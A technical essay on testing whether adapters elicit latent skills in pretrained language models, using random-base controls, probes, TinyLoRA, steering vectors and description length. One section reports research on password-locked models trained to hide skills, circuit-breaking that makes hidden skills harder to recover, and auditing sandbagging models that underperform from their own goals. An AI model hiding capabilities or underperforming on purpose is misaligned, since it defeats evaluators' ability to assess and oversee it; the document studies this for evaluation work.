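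Drawing more random bases doesn't correct a flaw in how they are built. If Tan, Du and Feng had drawn 19 random bases without the extra trained number, each would have had a largest logit of about 3.8, and all 19 would almost certainly have lost to the pretrained base. The test would then have given p = 0.05, but it would still have been wrong to conclude that adapters need pretrained features to memorize.

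### What one random base can show

A single success on a random base is enough to prove that the trained part can do the task without learned knowledge in the base. Tan, Du and Feng needed only one run to show that an adapter on a random base can store more than 3 bits per parameter.

A single failure is weaker evidence, since another draw or better settings might have succeeded. It can still be persuasive if the gap is much larger than the usual variation between random bases, but judging that requires an estimate of the variation. Nalagatla and colleagues used one random draw per model. Bad luck is unlikely to explain why they found none of 175 concepts in two different models, but the 11 concepts they found in random Mistral could easily have been 3 or 30 with another draw.

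Small differences from single runs are weak evidence. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that, in single runs, LoRA appeared to match full fine-tuning only in models above a certain size, but this size condition disappeared when the researchers repeated all the experiments with three random seeds. *DV-Lens* (2026) compares targeted edits to language models with random edits of the same size. It reports success rates of 31% and 3%, respectively, but warns that one random draw per comparison can't show how much the random results vary.

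### A short protocol

These steps cover the problems above, for an experimenter who wants to know whether an adapter's success depends on what its base learned:

1. Decide what score counts as success before running anything.
2. Build random bases of the same architecture and size as the pretrained one. Make some with standard initialization and others with weights matched to the trained matrices. If the claim is about the layers, add a version that keeps the trained embeddings.
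3. Set normalization scales to 1 or to their trained average, and measure any stored batch statistics again.
4. Give every base the same adapter in the same places, and either a new trained output layer or a trained output scale.
5. Search the same wide range of learning rates on each kind of base, and choose the best for each on separate validation data.
6. Train until the random bases stop improving, and report scores at several lengths.
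7. Where the task allows it, also run the adapter with no base at all, to check that the random layers aren't simply getting in the way.
8. With the settings fixed, draw at least 19 new random bases of each kind. Report p for each kind, together with the gap and the spread of the random scores.

If 19 adapter runs cost too much, three to five still give a rough idea of the spread, but they are too few to reach p = 0.05. A limited budget is better spent first on steps 2 to 6, because a few well-built random bases are more informative than many that share the same handicap.

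## If the pretrained base does better, does that show knowledge of the task?

If the pretrained base beats all 19 random ones under the protocol above, pretraining must have changed something that helps the adapter. A claim of latent knowledge requires such a gap, but pretraining changes many things about a network, and several of them can produce a gap even if the network has never learned the task.

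| What pretraining may have supplied | Example | A base that would also have it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that are easier to train | Better-scaled normalization layers | Random weights matched to the trained ones |
| Information about single words | "The" is almost always an article | Random layers with trained embeddings |
| General-purpose features | Looking back for an earlier copy of a word | A base pretrained on data without the skill |
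| Part of the skill | Multiplication, but in another notation | A base taught only that part |

Word embeddings alone, for example, accounted for about 16 of the 22 points that pretraining added to BERT's part-of-speech score with a mask.

### Pretraining on nonsense

Summarizing English news seems to require some knowledge of English. In *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021) pretrained T5-small, a transformer with 60 million parameters, on documents that contained no English. They made up 5,000 three-letter words and strung them together at random. A program then wrote a "summary" of each document using simple operations, such as copying the first sentence or the sentence with a certain keyword. They pretrained the network on 100,000 of these pairs, then fine-tuned it on real summaries.

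The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. The last column shows what share of the gap in scores between the random and the normally pretrained network was closed by pretraining on nonsense.

| Summaries | Random | Nonsense | Normal pretraining | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, longer summaries | 9.9 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 86% |
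| Basketball games | 4.0 | 39.1 | 37.5 | 105% |
| News, short summaries | 15.5 | 20.4 | 29.2 | 36% |
| Film reviews | 10.2 | 15.7 | 24.7 | 38% |

On the basketball reports, a network with no knowledge of English or sports closed the entire 33-point gap between the random and normally pretrained networks. Someone who compared only those two might have credited the gap to knowledge of English or sports.

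Krishna and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit comes from a starting point that is easier to train, and another of their experiments supports this. They pretrained a network to generate the second half of a nonsense document from the first half. The words were random, so the first half gave no information about the second, yet this pretraining raised the basketball score from 4.0 to 33.7.

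It didn't help with the longer news summaries, where copying seems to matter more. Pretraining a network to write out a whole nonsense document, including some missing words, raised the score on those summaries to 34.5. When the network had to write only the missing words, with nothing to copy, the score stayed at about 10. Summarizing news requires copying, so the nonsense base had a relevant skill even though it lacked English.

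Wu, Li and Liang (2022) simplified the pretraining further in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*. They fine-tuned the same kind of network on six tasks, including summarization, reading comprehension, translating Java into C#, and working out which chemicals react to form a given product. They then calculated the average share of the gap that each starting point closed.

| Starting point | Gap closed |
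|---|---|
| Pretrained on Wikipedia for 10,000 steps | 77% |
| Pretrained on puzzles about substituting symbols | 67% |
| Pretrained to copy a sequence without its repeated tokens | 65% |
| Pretrained to copy a sequence exactly | 46% |
| Random weights with the means and spreads of a synthetically pretrained network | 39% |
| Random weights with a lower scale in some normalization layers | 21% |

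The last of these changes a single number, the starting value of the normalization scales before the attention layers. Lowering it from the usual 1 to 0.2 raised the summarization score from 18.9 to 28.2. One number can't contain knowledge of how to summarize, but an experimenter who used the standard settings would have attributed those nine points to what the network learned in pretraining. Random weights matched to the trained ones remove some of this error.

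Both studies trained all the network's weights, so the shares could be quite different for an adapter.

### Bases that have never seen the skill

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) used restricted fine-tuning in *Learning Music Helps You Read*. They pretrained LSTMs on different kinds of data, froze them, and trained only the word embeddings on Spanish. They also numbered the words of each language separately, so that words shared by English and Spanish, such as "Chile", gave no advantage.

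The table shows each network's perplexity on Spanish. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing among, so lower is better. The last column puts the logarithm of perplexity on a scale where random words are 0% and Spanish is 100%.

| Pretraining data | Perplexity on Spanish | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, with Spanish word frequencies | 493 | 0% |
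| Piano music | 256 | 29% |
| Random symbols in matching pairs | 170 | 47% |
| Java code | 139 | 56% |
| Basque | 109 | 67% |
| English | 85 | 78% |
| Italian | 67 | 89% |
| Spanish | 52 | 100% |

A network that had seen only Italian closed 89% of the gap, and one trained on random symbols in matching pairs closed almost half. Most of the improvement therefore did not require the frozen LSTM to know Spanish, which comparing only the first and last rows would have hidden. The paired symbols differ from the random words mainly in that each symbol appears twice, so the network has to keep track of which ones still lack a partner. Nesting the pairs like parentheses made no difference. This suggests that an ability to look back at earlier items helps with Spanish, even when a network learns it from meaningless symbols.

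Transformers show a similar pattern. Lu and colleagues pretrained one on restoring hidden bits, then froze it and trained the same small parts as in their other experiments. It did better than a random transformer but worse than one pretrained on language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), transformers pretrained on grid patterns generated by simple rules had 22 times as many attention heads that detect earlier copies of a token as random transformers did. Resetting the attention weights also removed more of the benefit for language than resetting any other part. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), which used other abstract data, found instead that the feed-forward layers helped more with ordinary text and the attention layers with code. The general features a base picks up seem to depend on the pretraining data.

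Pretraining can affect later training even when the pretraining labels follow no rule. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), researchers pretrained image classifiers on photographs with random labels. This sometimes helped and sometimes hurt when they later trained the classifiers on new photographs with the right labels.

Pretraining a copy of a large language model without the target skill would be expensive, and it's hard to be sure that the training data never demonstrates the skill. An early checkpoint, saved before the skill appeared, is a cheaper substitute. Even a briefly trained network can be a strong comparison. In Wu and colleagues' Wikipedia result, a network trained for about 2% as many steps as the standard T5, on different text, still closed 77% of the gap. If a pretrained base clearly beats an early checkpoint, the reason is less likely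 to be the scale of its weights or its most basic features. But its general features may have kept improving after the checkpoint, or the checkpoint may already have had part of the skill.

### Part of a skill

Suppose a task takes two steps, and the pretrained base has learned only the first. An adapter that supplies the second step can bring this base to a perfect score. On a random base, the same adapter would have to supply both steps, and it might fail completely. The gap between their scores would then be as large as if the pretrained base had known the whole task.

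Donoway and colleagues report that teaching models multiplication in operator notation beforehand reduced the information they needed for a related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and that the later training then looked like elicitation. Anyone who claims latent knowledge therefore needs to specify which part of the task the base model knew, since a model may already be able to multiply without being able to solve the problems in the related task.

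Sometimes a model lacks only the format of the answer, such as writing "The answer is 12" instead of "12". Models learn this quickly, which can make early training look like a sudden gain in ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

### When the scores are equal

If the two bases score equally, the pretrained one may still have latent knowledge. Training on fewer labels can reveal a difference between them, as it did for Zhang and Bowman's LSTMs. The bases may also differ in how quickly they learn, how well training on one task carries over to another, or what happens when experimenters remove part of the network. Removal results need careful interpretation because the same information may exist in several places. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction from a network's activations doesn't test whether the network depends on it.

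Hewitt and Liang (2019) found another way to tell such bases apart in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a pretrained language model with two LSTM layers, and on a version that kept ELMo's trained word embeddings but had untrained LSTM layers. A linear probe scored 96.6% on the trained second layer and 96.3% on the untrained network, which suggests that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

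They then changed the labels. In a control task, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence, so "dog" might always be 7 and "cat" always 31. Pretraining can't have taught the network these tags, so the probe has to memorize them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Network | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
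|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers on ELMo's embeddings | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe memorized random tags much more easily from the untrained network, where words are easier to identify. It could therefore do well on the real tags by recognizing each word and recalling its usual tag. That is harder from ELMo's second layer, so the equal score there probably depends more on what the layer learned about grammar.

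### New labels or a new network

A control task changes the labels instead of replacing the pretrained network with a random one, so it tests how much the trained part can memorize using the pretrained network.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored almost the same on the real tags, 97.2% and 97.3%. On the random tags, they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. Because the larger probe can memorize even most random tags, its success on the real ones is much weaker evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer to 10 units, selectivity (real-tag accuracy minus random-tag accuracy) rose from 4.5 to 16.6, and accuracy on the real tags fell by only 0.1 points.

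*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property. That is too strong for claims about particular layers. The untrained LSTM layers had learned nothing, but they had a selectivity of 20.6 because the embeddings beneath them were trained.

Control tasks have other weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that the best solution to one is pure memorization. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. So the two tasks differ in more than whether the network could have learned them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially on a random model, so the score doesn't measure the probe alone. In the ELMo experiment, control-task accuracy was higher on the untrained layers, probably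 because the trained embeddings still made each word easy to identify.

A random-label control also needs to rule out the right shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success from a language model's internal states during its reasoning. If later states lead to success more often, a probe could predict success from a state's position alone. The control probes therefore used real labels shuffled only among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. The real probes still outperformed the control probes by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for another.

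Control tasks work for adapters too, and the shuffled addition table described earlier is one.

### Models with a skill hidden on purpose

Random bases and control tasks help catch adapters that succeed without latent knowledge. To find out how often an adapter fails on a base that has the knowledge, experimenters need a positive control, which is a base they know has it.

The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues are positive controls, because a locked model's score with the password measures how much skill there is to recover. For programming, a locked model with about 7 billion parameters imitated a weak model with about 1 billion when the password was absent.

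One good demonstration was often enough when the answers were long, and 512 worked little better than 4. The main failures came from the training signal:

- **Mediocre demonstrations:** answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, raised the locked model above Llama-7B's own level but often left it far below its score with the password, however many there were.
- **Demonstrations that were hard to imitate:** the reference explanations of code mistakes fell short, but explanations from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate recovered nearly all of the skill.
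- **Rewards without demonstrations:** reinforcement learning often worked when the locked model sometimes gave good answers. In mathematics, the locked model was imitating one that almost never found a solution, so there was little to reward.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. It introduced circuit-breaking, which makes the skill harder to recover by training the model's internal activations, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the skill from both ordinary and circuit-broken locked models, but activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs, did not. For writing code, only fine-tuning recovered the skill from the circuit-broken model. A model may therefore still have a skill that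 prompting and steering both fail to recover.

Skills hidden by password-locking may be easier to recover than skills hidden naturally. Greenblatt and colleagues note that they trained their models specifically to do well on the task, which may make the hidden skill more prominent than it would normally be. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives a similar warning about models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. An adapter that can't recover the skill from a password-locked model is probably too weak to rely on, but one that can might still miss a skill hidden in some other way.

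### Putting the bases together

Suppose an experimenter trains a small adapter on a language model with 50 examples, and the adapted model scores 88% on a task where guessing gets 25%. The experimenter then fits the same adapter, with the same examples, to four other bases of the same size.

| Invented scores | Never trained on the skill | Trained on the skill, then locked |
|---|---|---|
| **No general pretraining** | 30% (random base) | 85% |
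| **General pretraining** | 55% (skill-free base) | 90% (positive control) |

The language model beats the random base by 58 points, but 25 of those could come from general pretraining, since the skill-free base also beats the random base by 25. The other 33 points are much better evidence that the model had the skill. The positive control's 85% shows that the adapter can bring out an existing skill even without general pretraining. The language model's score is close to that, as one would expect if the adapter were bringing out a skill the model already had.

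A different score would change the conclusion. If the language model had scored 57%, it would still have beaten the random base by 27 points, but general features would explain nearly all of that gain. A score of 72% could mean that the model had part of the skill, or that it had all of it in a form harder to bring out than the locked model's.

Suppose the positive control had scored only 56%. The adapter would have failed to bring out a skill that was certainly present, so a score of 55% on the language model would be no evidence that it lacked the skill. If the skill-free base had scored 88%, then 50 examples would have been enough to teach the task to a model with good general features. The language model's 88% would then be no evidence that it already had the skill, even with a 58-point lead over the random base.

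## Do claims about a handful of trained parameters in large language models pass the test?

The strongest claims of latent knowledge come from experiments that train the fewest parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* compares training only randomly chosen parameters of pretrained language models with full fine-tuning. Training as few as 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. These counts are upper bounds on the number needed, since a better choice of parameters might achieve the same results with fewer.

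An S-shaped (logistic) curve fits the share recovered as the number of trained parameters grows. For example, if such a curve, plotted against the logarithm of the number of parameters, passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000, it gives about 19% at 10 and 81% at 1,000. The same pattern appeared across model sizes, model families and kinds of task, and in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

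The S-shape is weak evidence of latent knowledge. If an adapter recovers almost nothing with one parameter and almost everything with a million, its score has to rise somewhere in between, even on a random base. The rise takes notably few parameters, but judging that number requires a comparison with a random or skill-free base, and the abstract reports none.

### Mathematics with 13 trained numbers

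Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used even fewer. Their method, TinyLoRA, splits each frozen weight matrix W into simple patterns, ranks them by how strongly W applies them, and trains a new mixture of the strongest ones:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the r strongest patterns of W, with r = 2 in the main experiments. P₁ to Pᵤ are fixed random r by r matrices, and training changes only v₁ to vᵤ. If every matrix in the model shares the same v, the whole model has only u trained parameters.

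They trained these numbers by reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes solutions like the correct ones more likely. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, started at 76% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training 13 numbers raised its score to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

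In a second experiment, they trained the same model on 8,523 harder problems and tested it on six sets.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 64.6% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

On average, 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion.

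Before fine-tuning, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K in this table but 76% in the first experiment, most likely because the prompt or the way the program read the answers was different. If so, the model could have gained 12 of the first experiment's 15 points without training the 13 parameters. Greenblatt and colleagues define a model as having an ability if a reasonable prompt brings it out. By that definition, most of the gain would be elicitation, and showing this doesn't require a comparison with a randomly initialized model. The gains on the harder sets don't have such a simple explanation.

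Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for example toward longer solutions. They also note that Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models for the same score, and that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If it did, the 13 trained parameters may partly have brought out memorized solutions, which would also be latent knowledge but wouldn't help much with new problems.

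The training method also mattered. When the model learned from written solutions instead of rewards, training 13 parameters raised its GSM8K score only to 83%. Morris and colleagues explain that a written solution contains many details besides the right answer, and the model is trained to reproduce all of them. A reward provides at most one bit per attempt, which indicates whether the answer is right. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* supports this account. At the same accuracy on three-digit addition, an adapter trained on written answers stored about three times as much information about its particular examples as one trained by reinforcement learning.

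The same study planted two-digit secrets in the training answers. Training on the answers stored 92% of the secrets' bits, but reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely produced a secret and so earned no reward for it. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces occasionally. Success with reinforcement learning is therefore better evidence that the base model already had an ability than success with training on written solutions, although many small steps could still build an ability the model lacked at the start.

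Very small adapters also need suitable learning rates. The usual training algorithm moves each trained number by about the same amount per step, so 13 numbers together change a weight matrix about 3.6 times as much as one number does. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), which runs TinyLoRA from a single trained number upward, therefore sets the learning rate so that the weights change at the same speed however many numbers are trained.

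### Training one vector per layer

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained more parameters but used them in a simpler way. They added one trained vector, called a steering vector, to the output of each layer. Each layer's vector is the same for every token and problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors contain about 131,000 parameters in total.

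They trained four models with reinforcement learning on either GSM8K or MATH, a set of competition problems. On GSM8K, the steering vectors raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 1.1% to 70.4%, compared with 76.5% for full fine-tuning. The instruction-tuned version's score rose from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same as with full fine-tuning.

The starting score of 1.1% may understate the model's mathematical ability, because an answer counted only if the model put it in a box using a particular command. Some of the improvement probably came from learning this format. Sinii and colleagues also gave the weakest models more attempts at each problem. With 128 attempts and a 1.1% success rate, Llama-3.1-8B would produce one or two correct answers per problem on average, which is enough for reinforcement learning to start.

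MATH scores are better evidence of where the ability came from, because some of the models were trained only on the much easier GSM8K problems.

| Model | Untrained, on MATH | Vectors trained on GSM8K | Vectors trained on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 48.7% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 22.8% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 48.5% | 50.8% |

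Training on school-level problems gave at least 87% as much improvement as training on competition problems. These word problems about shopping and travel contain little of the algebra and geometry in MATH, so that knowledge must have come almost entirely from the base model.

Sinii and colleagues' own argument is weaker. Their working assumption is that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has, so they take the vectors' success as evidence that the base had the skill. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes this assumption as a widespread view of steering vectors. But it already contains most of the conclusion, and it doesn't hold for biases in general. Williams and colleagues trained only the biases of random networks, which had no learned features to amplify, and the networks still learned to recognize handwritten characters.

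They also looked for the tokens that each trained vector most resembles. In the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these included "because", "therefore" and "however", which fits the idea that the vectors encourage step-by-step reasoning. But a language model sorted the tokens into topics, and the paper shows no test of whether it would have found topics for random vectors too.

Neither Morris and colleagues nor Sinii and colleagues ran their method on a random or skill-free base.

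### How few numbers does a random network need?

Two older studies give some idea of what counts as a small number. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, started from random networks and trained them through a few numbers that each moved all the weights at once:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

θ₀ holds the network's D random starting weights, P is a fixed random table with D rows and d columns, and training changes only the d numbers in z. They raised d until the network reached 90% of the score of a fully trained one, and called that value of d the task's intrinsic dimension.

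To see why d can be much smaller than D, imagine 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, where the only requirement is that each group has a particular sum. Only ten sums have to be right, so ten trained numbers are enough, even though each moves all 1,000 weights in a random direction.

| Task | Network | All weights | Trained numbers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
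| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| Handwritten digits with random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| ImageNet | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | More than 500,000 |

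The CIFAR-10 figures are for passing just 50% accuracy, and the random-label figure is for memorizing the training images.

Training four numbers was enough for a random network to balance a pole perfectly, so training 13 numbers is remarkable only if the task would normally need many more.

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied nearly the same method to pretrained language models. RoBERTa-Large, a larger and more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, needed 207 trained parameters to detect whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 to detect whether two questions do. The smallest BERT tested needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same two tasks. All these figures include the output classifier.

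Comparing the 207 with the 750 that a random network needed for handwritten digits shows very little, because the tasks and networks are different. The 90% threshold can also make a task look easier than it is. Always answering "same meaning" gets about two thirds of the sentence pairs right, and if full fine-tuning gets 90% right, the threshold is 81%.

Aghajanyan and colleagues made a better comparison in the same study. They pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch for 200,000 steps, saved a copy every 10,000 steps, and measured the intrinsic dimension of six language tasks on the copies. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily as pretraining continued. The architecture, tasks and method stayed the same, so this is close to a random-initialization control with many levels of pretraining instead of two. But it doesn't include a measurement for the untrained network. Some tasks also lack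 measurements for the early copies, because either full fine-tuning couldn't beat always guessing the most common answer or the restricted training was unstable.

Li and colleagues tested 20 fully connected networks on handwritten digits and found that the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, although the largest network had 24 times as many weights as the smallest. Among pretrained language models, by contrast, larger ones generally needed fewer trained parameters, and Morris and colleagues saw the same trend on mathematics tasks. Size alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why large language models need so few. More likely, larger models learn more in pretraining that an adapter can use, although Li and colleagues' comparison covers only small networks and one easy task.

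Together, these results support the claim that pretraining greatly reduces how much an adapter has to specify, but they don't show which knowledge is responsible. The intrinsic dimension fell on all six language tasks, which could mean that the model was learning parts of each skill or that it was getting better at representing English.

### A control that is certain to fail

Morris and colleagues' experiment would be easy to run on a randomly initialized base model, but it would almost certainly fail. A random language model writes nearly random tokens from a vocabulary of about 150,000. Morris and colleagues made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts per problem on each pass and at most 4,096 tokens per attempt. Even if a correct answer needed only three particular tokens in a row, the chance that a random model would write one during the entire run would be about one in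 ten million.

A model that never answers correctly never gets a reward. Sinii and colleagues' training rule multiplies each update by the attempt's reward minus the average reward for that problem, so if every reward is zero, every update is zero. The random base would therefore fail whether 13 or 7.6 billion parameters were trained, and we could not infer from its failure what 13 parameters can hold.

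Training on written solutions would at least change the random model. But 7,500 word problems are far too few to learn both English and arithmetic from, so the model would almost certainly fail too, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues' random language model did.

This near-certain failure helps the claim of latent knowledge in one way. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, just enough for the sentence "Let's think step by step." At the 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter that LoRA adapters have stored in practice, they would hold only 26 to 44 bits. It is very hard to believe that a method for solving word problems, including the ability to read them, could fit in that space. So the explanation that worked for scales and shifts on CIFAR-10, that the trained parameters could hold the solution themselves, is weak here.

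But a pretrained model can already read English, follow a question and copy numbers, so the 13 trained parameters only have to supply whatever is missing. The adapter's success is strong evidence that the model already had the specific skill only if adapters would rarely succeed on a base that had general language ability but lacked that skill. The adapter fails on a random base whether such successes would be common or rare, so that failure doesn't show which is true.

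The same problem affects arguments about small datasets. The LessWrong post *thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation* describes an idealized elicitation task in which the dataset is "wildly insufficient to train a model from random initialization". A person who reads English can learn a card game from a page of rules that would be useless to someone who can't read, but that doesn't mean the reader already knew the game. The post avoids this problem with a second condition, that the model, GPT-4o mini, is already known to be competent at the task.

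### Comparisons with an uncertain result

Comparisons are more useful when they use base models that might succeed. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* compares versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct fine-tuned on only 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The version with 32 billion parameters recovered substantial reasoning performance, while those with 1.5 and 7 billion improved little or got worse.

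The smaller models can read the problems and write fluent English, so their failure is much more informative than a random model's. It shows that 29 solutions aren't enough to teach the skill to every competent language model. The 32-billion-parameter model may still have learned the skill faster rather than already having it. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a base model of the same size that lacks the skill.

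Experimenters can also withhold the correct answers, so that training can't supply them. In *Label-free steering* (2026), a model answers each problem several times and is rewarded for answers that agree with the majority. Training changes only about 100,000 bias parameters. The study reports that this works on text and carries over to reasoning about images and audio. Part of the improvement probably comes from the model learning to give its most common answer more consistently.

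### Counting bits instead of parameters

Excess description length (EDL) gives a graded measure where a random base gives only a predictable failure. Donoway and colleagues define it for n training examples as

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L(θ\*)

Here xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its correct label. θᵢ₋₁ is the model just before it trains on that example, and ℓ is its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. L(θ\*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

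Donoway and colleagues explain the formula as a message between two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical models. Bob has the inputs, and Alice sends him the labels one at a time. A label to which the model gives high probability takes few bits to send, and an improbable one takes many. After each label, both train their models on it in the same way. The sum is the length of the entire message. The second term is how many bits the same number of new labels would take with the finished model. The difference is the part of the message that improved the model's predictions.

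The example below has eight yes-or-no questions, and the losses are invented.

| Case | Loss on each example in turn, in bits | Sum | Finished model's loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 1.0, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Teaching | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Random labels | 1.0 every time | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The first model needs one or two examples to select which of its abilities to use. The second improves only after it has seen enough examples to learn a rule. With random labels there is no rule to learn, so the EDL is zero even if the model memorizes every label.

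The two kinds of learning also differ in how EDL per example changes with the amount of data. Suppose training stops early and the model's average loss on new examples equals its loss on the next example in the table. In the first case, EDL per example falls from 0.6 bits after two examples to 0.3 after four. In the second, it rises from 0.1 bits after two examples to 0.32 after five and 0.6 after seven. Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall as a sign of elicitation and an early rise as a sign of teaching.

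They report that these patterns held in experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with Llama 3 models, Qwen2.5 models and TinyStories-1B. If TinyStories-1B was trained only on simple children's stories, as its name suggests, it had almost no arithmetic skill before fine-tuning. *Bits That Count* similarly reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock much of a model's best performance when the ability is latent.

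Donoway and colleagues also divide EDL by the number of trained parameters. When training teaches an ability, adapters fall behind full fine-tuning once they have to absorb more than about 1 bit per parameter. For latent abilities, they fall behind at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter. Donoway and colleagues don't yet have a theory that explains these thresholds.

EDL can't replace a random base when a task is simple, because a simple rule takes few bits to learn anyway. It is more useful for hard tasks, since it lets us compare an early checkpoint, a smaller model and a skill-free base even when a random network would learn nothing.

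A random network that learns nothing has an EDL of about zero, as does a network trained on random labels. A pretrained model that needs only a hint also has a very small EDL, so a low value suggests elicitation only if the model's performance clearly improved.

The result also depends on the training method, including the learning rate, so a fair comparison has to use the same method for every base. Donoway and colleagues have worked out EDL only for training on correct answers, so someone would have to extend it to reinforcement learning before using it on the experiments of Morris and colleagues or Sinii and colleagues.

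Even then, a small EDL could come from general ability that makes the last step easy to learn, so the test still needs a skill-free base for comparison. If a language model absorbs 5 bits while learning a task, and a skill-free base of the same size absorbs 400 bits to reach the same score, general ability can't explain the difference.
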